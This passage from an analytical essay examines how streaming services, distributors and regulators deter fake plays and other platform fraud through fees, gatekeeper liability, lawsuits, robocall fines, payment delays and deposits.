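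Spotify also discourages spreading plays thinly by paying recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. It expects this to stop uploaders from collecting pennies on huge numbers of tracks. In the example, each track would need about five months of fake plays to qualify. The operator could keep at most about 241,000 tracks above the threshold, and plays that Spotify recognised as fake would presumably not count towards it. The minimum does not apply to songwriting royalties.

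The fee's main weakness is its high threshold. According to Hypebot's *Spotify to charge $10 per song for fake streams*, Spotify charges only when more than 90% of a song's plays are fake. A song with 1,000 real plays can therefore have 9,000 fake ones, worth $45 at half a cent a play, without incurring the fee. A song with a million real plays can have nine million fake ones, worth $45,000. Hypebot reported a complaint that Spotify seemed to imply that a 50% or 60% boost was acceptable, but even a 900% boost would avoid the fee. Spotify can still withhold royalties on the fake plays it detects, but the fee, which is meant to be the deterrent, falls mostly on tracks with hardly any real listeners.

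The threshold also changes the meaning of p. A track that only bots play is 100% fake, but Spotify has to recognise more than 90% of those plays as fake before it can charge the fee. If it recognises 80%, the operator loses most of the royalties but pays no penalty. The 8% in the table is the chance that Spotify identifies nearly all the fake plays on a given track in a given month, which is harder than detecting that some plays are fake.

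Once a track passes the threshold, the fee also does not deter further fake plays. Two thousand fake plays and two million cost the same €10, and only the withheld royalties grow. A high threshold is probably still worth keeping because it protects honest musicians whose songs pick up some bot plays. But a service could achieve much the same by also charging for any track above a fixed number of fake plays, whatever their share.

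### Signs of an effect

Apple offers the nearest thing to evidence that penalties reduce fraud. In 2023, it announced that manipulation on Apple Music had fallen by 30%, according to 9to5Mac. Schusser has since called the penalties "a very effective tool". *Apple Music has reportedly been penalizing streaming fraud since 2022*, a repost of a Billboard article, quotes Apple's figure that fake plays had made up only 0.3% of the total since it introduced new tools and policies in October 2022. If the 30% fall refers to that share, the earlier figure was about 0.43%.

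We would expect a drop like this if the penalties worked, but it could also have happened without them. Apple introduced new detection tools in the same month, and better detection could have discouraged operators even without a surcharge. Some of the fraud may have moved to other services, in which case honest musicians there would have lost what those on Apple's service gained. Apple may also have been recognising a smaller share of the fraud, which is also a possible explanation for a falling count of bans.

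Later figures do not show whether the penalties deterred fraud. *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion “fraudulent” music streams last year* (Ross, 2026) values the fake plays that Apple caught in 2025 at around $17 million. At the rates then in force, the penalties on that sum would have been between $850,000 and $4.25 million, far less than the royalties themselves. RouteNote reports that the share of fake plays last year was closer to 0.3% than 0.5%, roughly the same as in 2023. The detected share therefore seems to have stayed about the same while the lower rates remained in force. That may be why Apple doubled the rates, though a steady deterrent effect would produce the same pattern.

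Services are also hard to compare. The same Billboard article gives Spotify's share as below 1% and Deezer's as 7%, but warns that each service may define fraud differently and that some have free, ad-supported tiers. On a service without a free tier, an operator generally has to pay for each bot's subscription, which would discourage fraud even without a penalty.

Apple could have learned much more from doubling the penalty rates if it had first raised them for a random half of its distributors. If fake plays had then fallen further among those distributors than among the rest, better detection could not have explained the difference, because it would have affected both halves. Apple would still have had to check whether operators had switched distributors.

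Spotify has published no comparable figure. In an earlier version of its help page on artificial streaming, Spotify said it believed the charges "will meaningfully deter" bad actors and the distributors that deal with them. In the current version, *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams*, it says it believes the measure "meaningfully deters" them, but it gives no data for either statement. EmuBands still lists the fee at €10. In October, *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (Paul, 2026) reported removals and filtering rather than a higher charge. If the fee had sharply reduced the number of wholly fake tracks, Spotify could show this fairly easily by publishing how many tracks it charged for each month since April 2024 and an estimate of how many it missed.

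## The case for making distributors and other intermediaries pay

Spotify sends its €10 charge to the label or distributor that delivered the track, since Spotify may not know who ran the bots. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the case for penalising intermediaries in *Gatekeepers* (1986). Kraakman's gatekeepers are third parties who could have stopped someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, such as accountants who sign a fraudulent company's accounts. Gatekeepers are often easier to find than wrongdoers and have more money to lose. They also tend to earn little from any one client, so a fairly small penalty can make helping a wrongdoer unprofitable.

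Kraakman thought making gatekeepers pay makes sense only where penalties on wrongdoers are too weak and gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to act. Gatekeepers must also be able to detect the wrong at a reasonable cost, and wrongdoers must not be able to get the same help from somebody less careful.

Music distributors are reasonably good candidates for financial penalties. An independent operator generally needs one to reach the big streaming services. The distributor sees what each client uploads, whose name is on the account and where the royalties go, and Smith's thousands of oddly titled tracks might have looked suspicious from that information alone. But it doesn't see who is listening. In *This Masquerade* (Soni, Sinner and colleagues, 2025), a conference panel transcript, Patra Sinner, general counsel of the distributor Symphonic, says that distributors get only limited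 data from the services, which makes it hard to penalise a client or cut one off.

Apple Music sends distributors daily reports of flagged plays and monthly reports of the plays it excluded. In return, Apple's *Stay one step ahead of stream manipulation* asks them to write rules against fake plays, check audio and images for impersonation before delivery, and hire an outside auditor. The reports matter for the design of penalties because a distributor can do little about fake plays it hasn't been told about.

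The argument applies less well to app stores, where most developers contract directly with Apple or Google and there is no distributor to bill. It fits advertising better, since agencies and resellers often stand between the network and the operator.

### Passing the fee on

When Spotify charges for a track, the distributor looks up the client who uploaded it and usually takes the €10 from that client's balance. If the balance is empty, the distributor has to try to collect the money from the client or absorb the loss. Symphonic's contracts already covered "improper activity" when Spotify was discussing its fees in 2022, and Sinner says that section has since grown to about two pages.

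A good reason to pass the fee on is that the client often chose to buy the plays. If the distributor always paid, a musician could hire a promotion service knowing that someone else would pay the fee. But a distributor that recovers its fees has less reason to look for abusers before they upload.

Let F be the fee, x the number of penalised tracks that screening would have stopped, r the share of fees that the distributor recovers from clients, and C the cost of screening. Screening pays for itself when

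(1 − r)Fx > C

Suppose a distributor delivers 10,000 tracks a month and Spotify charges it €10 for each of 200 of them, a total of €2,000. Screening all 10,000 would cost 10 cents a track, or €1,000, and would stop 140 of the 200, saving the distributor €1,400 in charges.

| Share of fees recovered from clients | Fees borne without screening | Fees borne with screening | Net result of screening |
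|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €2,000 | €600 | €400 gain |
| 25% | €1,500 | €450 | €50 gain |
| 50% | €1,000 | €300 | €300 loss |
| 80% | €400 | €120 | €720 loss |

Once the distributor recovers more than about 29% of its fees, it saves money by not screening. The 140 fake tracks that screening would have stopped then go online, and the streaming service collects €2,000 in fees instead of €600.

Distributors will recover fees more easily from some clients than others, though. A working musician probably has royalties in the account, while the owner of a throwaway account may have withdrawn everything. The fees a distributor can't recover therefore come mostly from the operators whom bans deter least, so it still has some reason to watch for them. But holding their earnings for longer may be cheaper than screening their music.

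A streaming service could also require distributors to absorb part of the fee, like the deductible on an insurance policy. If the distributor absorbed half, both it and the client would stand to lose money. Distributors would be tempted to get around the rule by charging the client a separate "handling fee", and if they could not, they would spread the cost over all their clients. In the example, absorbing all €2,000 would add 20 cents to the price of each track, and honest musicians would pay most of the total.

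### Charging for the whole catalogue

A service could charge a distributor according to the share of its plays that are fake, instead of billing for individual tracks. Visa and Mastercard similarly charge banks whose merchants have too many disputed payments. If the service allowed 1% and charged twice the royalties on anything above that, a distributor with a billion plays a month, 2% of them fake, would have 10 million fake plays over the limit. At half a cent each, those plays are worth $50,000, so the charge would be $100,000. The distributor could avoid it by halving its fraud rate.

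This charge is harder to pass on because it is not tied to any particular client. It also lets the distributor choose the cheapest way to reduce fraud, such as identity checks, upload limits or slower payments.

The weakness of this scheme is that the allowance grows with the distributor's size. At one per cent, a distributor with a billion plays a month could carry 10 million fake ones, worth $50,000, while a distributor with 10 million plays could carry only 100,000, worth $500. A bot operator would therefore be safer with a very large distributor, where honest clients' plays keep the fake share low. A distributor could also lower its rate by signing a popular label, without removing any bots, or by turning away beginners, whose few plays can become mostly fake if one bot-driven playlist picks them up. Charging for every fake play from the first would remove the advantage of size, but it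 would also bill careful distributors for some fraud they could not have prevented.

A service can also end a distributor's delivery contract, which is the equivalent of a ban. This would probably put a small distributor out of business, so the threat should be a strong deterrent. The threat is much less credible against a large distributor, because the service would also lose a lot of legitimate music. DistroKid, the largest by volume, says it delivers about 40% of all new music for more than four million artists, and it surely knows that no service would want to lose them. (Meta depends in a similar way on the agencies that bring it Chinese advertisers.) A service could more easily carry out a milder version, in which it stops accepting new tracks only from accounts whose owners the distributor has not identified.

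For individual tracks, the most practical of these designs seems to be a fee that the distributor partly absorbs. Distributors whose overall record stays bad could also face limits on new deliveries. Both measures depend on the service's own detection, and neither requires the service to carry out a threat that would hurt it as much as the distributor.

### The Streaming Integrity Initiative

Screening is also hard to sustain when competitors don't do it. Sinner says Symphonic pays for each identity check, and that some artists never bring in enough to cover it. If a check costs $2 and the distributor keeps 15% of royalties, an artist has to earn about $13, or nearly 2,700 plays at half a cent each, just to cover the check. A competitor that skips the check is cheaper to run and lets artists join faster, and an operator who fails the check can go there instead. Katherine Reilly, a former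 prosecutor who supervised the charges against Smith, told the same panel that one streaming service removed him quickly, but that he lasted much longer on the next.

In September 2026 the recording industry's international trade body, IFPI, launched an agreement meant to bring distributors up to a common standard. Houghton (2026), in *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*, lists the five commitments of this Streaming Integrity Initiative:

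- Verify clients' identities and their rights to the music.
- Check recordings before delivery for copyright infringement, misleading information and risks related to AI.
- Investigate suspicious rises in plays and act against repeat offenders.
- Share information, where the law allows, so that a banned client cannot simply move to a competitor.
- Audit anti-fraud tools regularly and keep them up to date.

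These five commitments go well beyond an earlier voluntary code from IFPI (2021), whose signatories agreed to "use reasonable efforts to communicate a zero-tolerance approach" to stream manipulation. But none of the five carries a penalty for a distributor that breaks it, so a service that wanted to penalise careless distributors would still have to write the commitments into its own contracts.

Universal, Sony and Warner all signed, along with distributors including CD Baby, FUGA, Symphonic, RouteNote and Ditto Music. As of 16 September, DistroKid, Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore, UnitedMasters, ONErpm, Stem, LANDR, Amuse and TikTok's SoundOn had not. Their absence doesn't necessarily mean they are indifferent to fraud. DistroKid, Believe, TuneCore and UnitedMasters were founding members of an earlier effort, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Believe,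 EMPIRE, Spotify, Amazon Music and more team up*. But the gap is large, because an operator turned away by every signatory could try a non-signatory that handles 30% to 40% of new music.

The initiative has also published figures that look bad for DistroKid. *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (Boles, 2026) reports that DistroKid had distributed 75.8% of the 1,551 AI-made tracks found among submissions to the initiative's charts from January to March 2026. If DistroKid delivers 40% of all new music, and if the sample resembled uploads in general, a DistroKid track would be almost five times as likely to be AI-made as a track from elsewhere. But there is little reason to think that tracks submitted to charts are typical. Making music with AI is also not fraud, and Sinner warned the panel against inferring one from the other. The figures suggest that DistroKid is popular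 with people who use AI to make music, but they are almost no evidence of how many of those people use bots to play it.

### Universal's lawsuits

Record companies have also sued to make distributors pay. These cases are mainly about copyright, so they concern unauthorised recordings more than fake plays, but they raise the same question of how much a distributor must check. The sums at stake are far larger than Spotify's fees.

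In November 2024 Universal, ABKCO and Concord sued Believe and TuneCore for at least $500 million. Their central claim, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *$500 Million Copyright Clash*, was that TuneCore knowingly distributed infringing recordings, including altered versions of songs by Ariana Grande, Justin Bieber and Billie Eilish. The parties settled in April 2026 on undisclosed terms. Unchained Music's *Universal Music Group and Believe Quietly Settled the $500 Million TuneCore Copyright* argues that the suit was really aimed at a practice shared by every self-service distributor, which is delivering the music clients upload with little human review. That seems right, and it is why the settlement left open whether other distributors are liable for the same practice.

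Universal sued DistroKid in a Delaware federal court on 15 September 2026, according to Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*. Universal says that DistroKid distributed sped-up and slowed-down copies of its recordings, and kept sending tracks to other services after acknowledging that it lacked the rights. It also accuses DistroKid of deceptive practices, alleging that it presents itself as an ally against AI "slop" and manipulation while flooding the services with both. Universal says the suit "is not about" clearly labelled AI music.

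The exhibits list 1,000 recordings. US law sets damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so the total for those recordings could range from $750,000 to $150 million. Universal says it expects to find thousands more.

On 4 December DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case. Boles reports that DistroKid called the claim of inadequate filtering "flat-out wrong" and said Universal had sued to "hobble" a rival. DistroKid says that, out of tens of millions of recordings, Universal points to five instances in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that the streaming services had not flagged. Universal has until 15 January 2027 to respond.

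DistroKid says it has no reason to welcome abusers because it charges a flat fee and earns nothing extra when clients upload more. The flat fee does remove one incentive, since a distributor that took 15% of royalties would have made about $180,000 a year from the $1.2 million that Smith projected. But a flat-fee distributor still earns more when an operator spreads tracks over many accounts and pays for each one. Reilly said that people committing streaming fraud now use different identities and disguised locations to look like hundreds of separate uploaders.

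A distributor may have no reason to keep abusers out, even if it has no reason to welcome them. Suppose an account costs $25 a year. The distributor gets $25 whether the client is a folk singer or a bot operator, and screening either of them costs money. Having to absorb a €10 fee for each penalised track would change this, because three such tracks would cost the distributor more than the account brings in.

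Universal alleges a different motive, claiming that DistroKid tolerates unauthorised uploads because a larger catalogue raises the company's value. The private equity firm CVC agreed in July to buy a majority stake, and *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft* (Houghton, 2026) puts the deal at $2 billion. A buyer might well pay more for a fast-growing company, but the sale alone doesn't show that DistroKid let abuse through to raise the price.

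DistroKid also argues that Universal, with about 35% of the recorded-music market, would gain more from inflated plays than a distributor would. But Universal gains only when more than 35% of the fake plays are on its own recordings. In the earlier example of a $1 million pool and 199 million real plays, Universal's 35% earns $350,000. Adding a million fake plays to songs it doesn't own cuts its income to $348,250, while adding them all to its own songs raises it to $353,250. The second case could happen, but Universal isn't suing over that kind of fraud, and it loses money when bots play an independent operator's AI tracks.

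DistroKid argues more convincingly that Universal's own distribution businesses, which include CD Baby and FUGA, would face the same objections, since they also let large numbers of musicians upload music. These businesses compete with DistroKid for clients, so Universal might benefit from a legal standard that only a wealthy distributor could afford to meet.

### What the Cox decision changes

In March 2026 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold companies responsible for other people's copyright infringement. It ruled unanimously that Cox Communications, an internet provider, was not liable for piracy by its customers, over which major record labels had sought $1 billion. According to *Headlines May 2026* (2026), a digest from BIEM, an international body for songwriters' rights organisations, the decision limits internet providers' copyright liability to cases where they intentionally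 induce infringement.

This is a serious setback for gatekeeper liability in copyright. Kraakman's gatekeeper is liable for failing to refuse a wrongdoer. If a provider is liable only when it encourages piracy, it isn't liable for failing to cut off a known pirate and can avoid the effort of doing so.

Cox's value to a distributor is less clear. The case concerned secondary liability, meaning responsibility for infringement by somebody else. Unlike an internet provider, which carries whatever its customers send, a distributor delivers copies of particular recordings to particular services and handles the royalties. Universal accuses DistroKid of distributing the recordings. If a court agreed, it could find DistroKid liable for its own infringement, and Cox would be little help. If the court instead saw the client as the infringer and DistroKid as a conduit, DistroKid could argue that it never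 encouraged anyone to break the law.

The decision also does not directly affect claims of deceptive practices, or a contract in which a distributor agrees to pay Spotify €10 a track. It does not settle anything about most fake plays either. When Smith's bots played songs that Smith owned, the offence was fraud, which did not require proof that the songs infringed a copyright.

Fraud law could also apply to intermediaries. Prosecutors charged none of the companies that handled Smith's music, but Reilly thinks a company that saw warning signs and deliberately avoided learning more could be criminally liable. She said it would have been irresponsible to test that theory in the first case of its kind. Speaking in 2025, before Cox, she also expected civil liability for companies that ignore such signs. Cox makes civil liability for copyright infringement less likely, at least for companies that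 resemble internet providers. Cox may also have strengthened Believe's position in the weeks before Believe settled, but the terms are secret, so this is a guess.

### The October takedowns

The main objection to making distributors pay is that they will protect themselves by removing innocent people's music. Suppose a record company complains about a song, and the complaint has a probability q of being right. If the distributor leaves the song up and the complaint is right, it pays damages D. If it removes the song, it loses v, the profit from that client. A distributor that cares only about money removes the song when

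qD > v

A distributor that collects a $25 annual fee and risks the legal minimum of $750 in damages should remove any song with more than a 3.3% chance of infringing. If the damages are $30,000, the threshold falls below 0.1%. The calculation leaves out the musician's losses. The example is crude, since it assumes that a single complaint would lead to damages, but it shows how strongly the incentive can favor removal, particularly for a distributor that charges low fees.

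Something like this may have happened at DistroKid a few weeks after Universal sued it. In early October, Nashville singer-songwriter Josh Sahunta found that his 2022 album *Mellowdrama* had disappeared from Spotify. Within days it was also gone from Apple Music and YouTube. ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that DistroKid flagged his account and froze his royalties. Customer support eventually told him the reason was copyright infringement, but not which recordings he had supposedly copied or who had complained. Sahunta says he wrote and recorded the album himself.

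Another musician, McGwire, said he had lost six songs. Houghton (2026), in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*, reports that one was removed for an uncleared sample, although the song he had allegedly sampled came out two years after his own. Other artists reported losing original acoustic recordings, cover songs they were paying to license through DistroKid, and recordings old enough to be out of copyright. Many of the notices gave only Universal's name and offered no way to dispute the removal.

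DistroKid's Amanda Ferri replied that "a very small number of recordings" had been removed "in response to claims made by UMG". She said the company regretted the disruption and was working to minimise it. Universal did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

DistroKid confirms the removals, but the artists' innocence is less well established. Most of the evidence is the artists' own word, and no court or independent reviewer has examined their recordings. McGwire's account is the most persuasive because anyone can compare the two songs' release dates. But both songs might contain the same older recording. In that case, a matching system could have produced a false match, and McGwire's use of the older recording could still have been unlawful.

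The scale is unknown too. Houghton puts DistroKid's catalogue at more than 20 million tracks, so if "very small" meant one in 10,000, that would still be 2,000 tracks. Nobody has published how many tracks were removed, how many were restored on appeal, or how many actually infringed. If the lawsuit goes ahead, Universal's lawyers will probably get to see DistroKid's takedown records, which could answer some of these questions.

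It is also unclear who made the mistakes, if they were mistakes. Houghton attributes the removals to "aggressive automated sweeps" by a distributor frightened of damages. DistroKid's statement cites claims from Universal. If those claims prompted the removals, Universal may have made the errors, and DistroKid's fault was acting on the claims without checking them.

The lawsuit also cannot explain all of DistroKid's poor treatment of artists. Music Business Worldwide's *DistroKid faces potential class-action lawsuit over how it handles takedown requests* describes an earlier proposed class action, in which a small label complained that DistroKid would not say which platforms had received takedown requests against its music. The label's suit alleges that DistroKid told it to settle the matter with the person who had made the requests, and kept withholding the platforms' names even after hearing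 that this person had broken off contact. DistroKid faced no $150 million claim in that case, so it probably has other reasons for giving artists so little help, such as the cost of customer service when each client pays a small fee.

These cases are about copyright claims, but a distributor facing a €10 fee would have much less reason to remove a client hastily. If removing the client loses it $25 and keeping the client risks one €10 charge, it would do better to keep the client and pay any charge. The risk of hasty removals grows with the size of the penalty, which is an argument for many modest charges over a few very large ones.

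Making wrongful removals expensive would also help. Suppose the distributor owed the musician w whenever it removed an innocent song. It would then remove a song only when

qD > v + (1 − q)w

With D and w both at $750 and v still at $25, the threshold rises from 3.3% to about 52%, so the distributor would need to think the complaint more likely right than wrong before removing the song. If a record company made the complaint, it could reasonably be made to pay some of w, since it can best check its own claims. A cheaper safeguard would be to tell the musician who has complained and about which recording before the song comes down, which would have let McGwire respond with a release date.

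## Whether the money can be collected

A distributor that owes Spotify €10 will normally pay because it has a business to protect, but the client who ran the bots may have no assets to collect. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed what happens when people cannot pay what they owe. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since that is all they can lose, and raising the liability to $1 million would make no difference. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof. Shavell used the term for anyone who cannot pay in full, even if they can pay part.

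In the formula for expected profit, S counts only penalties that the platform collects. If the platform can reach assets worth A, then S is the listed penalty or A, whichever is smaller.

The operator in the earlier example, with 100,000 tracks, owes about $108,200 in fees after Spotify catches a tenth of them. The other 90,000 tracks have earned about $89,300. The distributor can take all of that money if it is still in the operator's account, leaving the operator with nothing from the month's fraud. If the operator has already withdrawn it, the distributor collects nothing, and the operator does as well as if Spotify had never introduced the fee.

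A graduated penalty also stops increasing once the operator's account is empty. A balance of $500 covers 46 of Spotify's fees. After that, another penalised track costs the operator almost nothing, so the argument that graduated penalties give offenders a reason not to do worse no longer applies.

Shavell wrote about accidents, such as a fire at a nightclub whose owner cannot cover the damage. The problem is probably worse with deliberate fraud, because an operator who expects a penalty can limit in advance how much money can be collected.

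Most of his remedies have counterparts on platforms. One is to hold a richer party responsible, as Spotify does with distributors. Another is to require people to have assets or insurance before they take part. He also considered prison, which can deter people who have no money to lose. Smith was sentenced to prison and agreed to give up more than $8 million, but only the prison sentence can be enforced regardless of how much money he has left.

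### Robocall fines

An authority may collect very little of a large penalty, as US fines for robocalls (automated phone calls, often scams) show. Harton (2019), citing reports in *Ars Technica* and *The Wall Street Journal*, writes that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the phone network, had fined robocallers and other illegal telemarketers $208 million over four years. The government had collected $6,790, about three cents per $1,000. An FCC spokesman said that many of those the agency tries to punish are individuals and small operations.

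Collection did not improve much afterwards. The Justice Department collected nothing in 2022 or in the first eleven months of 2023, according to FCC figures quoted by Commsrisk, a telecoms news site. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) gives the same result for 2024. The only robocall fine the FCC finalised that year was $6 million against Steve Kramer, who sent New Hampshire voters calls with an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice. In December the FCC referred the unpaid fine to the Justice Department, its tenth such referral since 2018.

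Callers' lack of money only partly explains unpaid fines, because the FCC cannot collect them itself and the Justice Department has to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's penalties in June because they are not binding. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts that a lower court in the related Verizon case had held that the department "needs to initiate a collection action" before a carrier must pay. This applies even to carriers that can afford their fines, such as AT&T and Verizon. A robocall fine may therefore go unpaid because the caller is broke or because the department has not sued, and the totals do not separate the two.

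A platform can collect a penalty without going to court while it still holds the operator's earnings. Once the operator has withdrawn them, the platform would have to find the operator and sue, which is hardly worth doing for $500.

The FCC can also remove phone companies from its Robocall Mitigation Database, a sanction that requires no collection. Phone companies must file in the database, and other companies may not accept calls directly from a provider that is missing from it. Keith (2026) reports in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* that on 13 November 2026 the agency removed eight providers that had ignored requests for information about suspected illegal robocalls. Other companies had two days to block the eight providers' traffic. The FCC says it has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025. Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?*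 that the agency went further on 19 November, voting to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers.

Removal clearly avoids the problem of collecting penalties, but nobody seems to have shown that it has reduced robocalls. The eight providers were removed for failing to answer questions, so the 1,400 are not a count of proven robocallers. The FCC's complaint figures end in 2024, just before that count begins. Complaints about sales calls to people on the national Do Not Call list rose by 26% that year, to 73,028, after two years of decline. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* puts illegal robocalls in the billions each month.

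The agency has also tried to fine companies further along the call path. Roth Jackson's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider* describes an April 2026 case against Voxbeam, which allegedly accepted calls from a foreign provider that was not in the database. This is the same approach as billing a music distributor.

In July the FCC asked, in *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), whether to require a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the company does not. The agency expects this would make penalties easier to collect. It also thinks that banks would screen out some bad companies, and that a company it had removed would need a new letter before it could return under another name. The proposal is not yet a rule, and the FCC has not settled on an amount or decided whether to exempt firms that have operated for three years.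 The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, supports a bond or letter of credit so that registered companies are "more than hollow shell companies".

### Paying later

Streaming services and ad networks can secure the money more simply by delaying payment, because they are the ones who owe it to the operator. Benjamin Edelman, who spent years investigating online advertising fraud, argued for this in affiliate marketing, where merchants pay commissions to websites that send them customers. Some affiliates claim commissions on customers they did not send.

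Edelman wrote in *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud* (2008) that a merchant who caught a cheat normally closed the account and withheld the current month's commission. Most merchants thought they could do nothing about earlier payments, so a cheat had little to lose by trying.

*Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears* (Edelman, 2009) models a merchant or network that hires many small partners and cannot tell at first which are honest. It discovers the bad ones only with some probability, and only after a while. Bad partners are judgment-proof, so the worst it can do is refuse to pay them. Everyone prefers money now to money later. The merchant chooses how long to wait before paying, and can raise its commission to make up for the wait. Edelman looks for delays at which all or nearly all of the partners who still want to join are honest.

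Delaying payment gives the merchant more time to notice fraud and leaves more unpaid money to withhold when the merchant does notice. An honest partner expects to receive everything eventually and loses only the use of the money in the meantime. In Edelman's illustration, a merchant with a 50% chance of catching a cheat in one month might have an 80% chance in three. If the merchant had a new 50% chance each month, the figure would be 87.5%, so Edelman was allowing for the likelihood that cheats who aren't caught in the first month are harder to catch.

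The earlier throwaway account, which earns g = $30 a month against a monthly detection chance of h = 0.5, shows how much a delay can achieve. To keep things simple, assume that running the bots costs almost nothing. Without a delay, the operator expects to collect g/h = $60, well above the $20 price of a replacement. If the platform instead waits d months, each month's earnings have to survive d more chances of detection:

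expected payout = g(1 − h)^d / h

With a two-month delay, a month's earnings have a one-half chance of passing each of two checks, so the platform pays out on average only a quarter of what the account earns. The operator expects $15, less than the $20 a new account costs.

| Payout delay | Share of earnings ever paid | Expected payout per account | Monthly detection chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
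| None | 100% | $60 | Impossible |
| 1 month | 50% | $30 | 60% |
| 2 months | 25% | $15 | 45% |
| 3 months | 12.5% | $7.50 | 37% |
| 6 months | 1.6% | $0.94 | 26% |

The first three columns assume a 50% detection chance. The last column shows the detection chance above which the expected payout falls below the price of a replacement account. Each extra month of delay adds less benefit than the one before, so a fairly short delay can give a platform much of the benefit.

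Running costs make the delay more effective because the operator has to pay them even if the platform never pays out. Suppose the account takes in $40 a month and the bots cost $10, leaving the same $30. With a two-month delay, the operator expects to receive $20 over the life of the account and spend $20 on bots. The operator then breaks even if the account is free, and loses $20 if they have to buy it at the usual price.

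But the result depends heavily on the chance of detection. If that chance were 10% a month, an account would last ten months on average and earn $300. The platform would then have to delay payment for more than two years to bring the expected payout below $20. Edelman also warned that affiliates with unusually high profit margins are particularly hard to deter. A delay helps a platform that catches fraud reliably but slowly, though it does little against fraud the platform would never notice.

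### What the delay costs, and the 71% estimate

Delaying payment also costs honest partners money. If a publisher earns $1,000 a month and can borrow or invest at 1% a month, a two-month delay costs it about $20 on each month's earnings. The publisher also goes unpaid for the first two months, which may matter more to a small business than the $20.

Edelman proposed paying honest partners a bonus to compensate them for the delay. The bonus is affordable if it costs less than the fraud the delay prevents. Suppose partners value money at 1.5% a month and the network earns 0.5% a month on cash it holds. A two-month delay then requires a bonus of about 3%, of which the network recovers about 1% in interest, for a net cost of 2%. If cheats take $5 of every $100 in commissions and the delay stops 71% of that, the network saves $3.55 and spends a net $1.90 on bonuses for the other $95. The network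 would break even if cheats took about 2.7% of commissions.

By this arithmetic, delaying everyone's royalties on Apple Music would cost about four times what it saved, even if it stopped every fake play, because Apple says fake plays make up less than half a percent of the total. The delay would save more than it cost only if the real share of fake plays were several times the detected share. Delaying royalties only for new accounts would cost much less.

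Edelman estimated that a leading affiliate network could have removed 71% of its fraud, without lowering its profit, by delaying payments to affiliates for the right length of time. According to Chief Marketer's *How To Reduce Affiliate Fraud*, that delay would have been two to four months, and the data came from a network with 4,357 affiliates in 2007. The network never tested the delay experimentally, so the 71% depends on the model's assumptions about how affiliates weigh costs and benefits. It also comes from a single network almost twenty years ago. I trust the direction of the effect much more than its size.

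Paying partners more can also make fraud more attractive, because a bonus increases what an undetected cheat collects. In *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence*, a later theoretical study, the ad network therefore chooses its detection settings and its payments to publishers together.

### Deposits, reserves and entry fees

A platform can also secure money by charging for entry, taking a deposit or withholding part of an account's earnings. An entry fee, such as Google Play's registration fee, is the simplest. But honest developers don't get it back, so it costs them as much as it costs an operator.

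A forfeitable deposit costs honest people much less, because the platform returns it after a period of good behaviour. A rolling reserve requires no money up front. The platform pays most of each month's earnings promptly and holds the rest for some months, releasing the oldest part as new earnings come in.

The table compares the terms that would deter the operator of the $30-a-month account, assuming a 50% monthly chance of detection, a $20 replacement cost and a 1% monthly discount rate.

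| Design | Terms needed | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Just over $40 | The whole fee |
| Deposit | Just over $40, returned after a year | About $5 in lost interest |
| Rolling reserve | About 68% of earnings, held for six months | About 4% of earnings |
| Payout delay | All earnings, held for two months | About 2% of earnings |

The reserve works poorly here because the operator collects the other 32% of earnings immediately and doesn't expect the account to last. A 20% reserve would still leave an expected payout of about $48. Reserves work better against a large operator who stays for months. Holding back 20% of $99,216 a month for six months would build up about $119,000, which would cover the $108,200 in Spotify fees that the operator in the first example could avoid by emptying the account.

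A platform can draw on a deposit from the first day, before the account has earned anything. But the deposit has to rise steeply when detection is poor. With a 10% monthly chance of detection, the account would earn $300 and about 28% of operators would get their deposit back at the end of the year, so the platform would need to ask for roughly $390. A developer with a finished app could probably afford that, but many musicians never earn that much from streaming.

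Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied a similar trade-off in a rule that people must own a certain amount before they may do something risky. He found that the best requirement is always lower than the harm they might cause. If the requirement equals the full harm and the authority lowers it slightly, the people it newly admits can pay for nearly all the damage they might do, so they have nearly the right incentives. Some of them will do something worthwhile that the old rule prevented, and that gain is larger than the small loss from the others.

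For a platform, this is an argument against requiring a deposit large enough to cover the worst harm any account could do. However, a platform only has to hold the deposit, whereas the authority in Shavell's model has to know what people own. Operators therefore cannot defeat the platform's rule by hiding their other assets.

Shavell also compared asset requirements with compulsory insurance. Someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay only $1,000. If they have to buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a $5,000 premium, which is closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. Insurance works best when the insurer can see how careful its customer is and charge accordingly. An outside insurer would struggle to judge an unknown musician who earns $50 a year. The distributor could do this more easily, and it is already a sort of insurer when it absorbs Spotify's fees.

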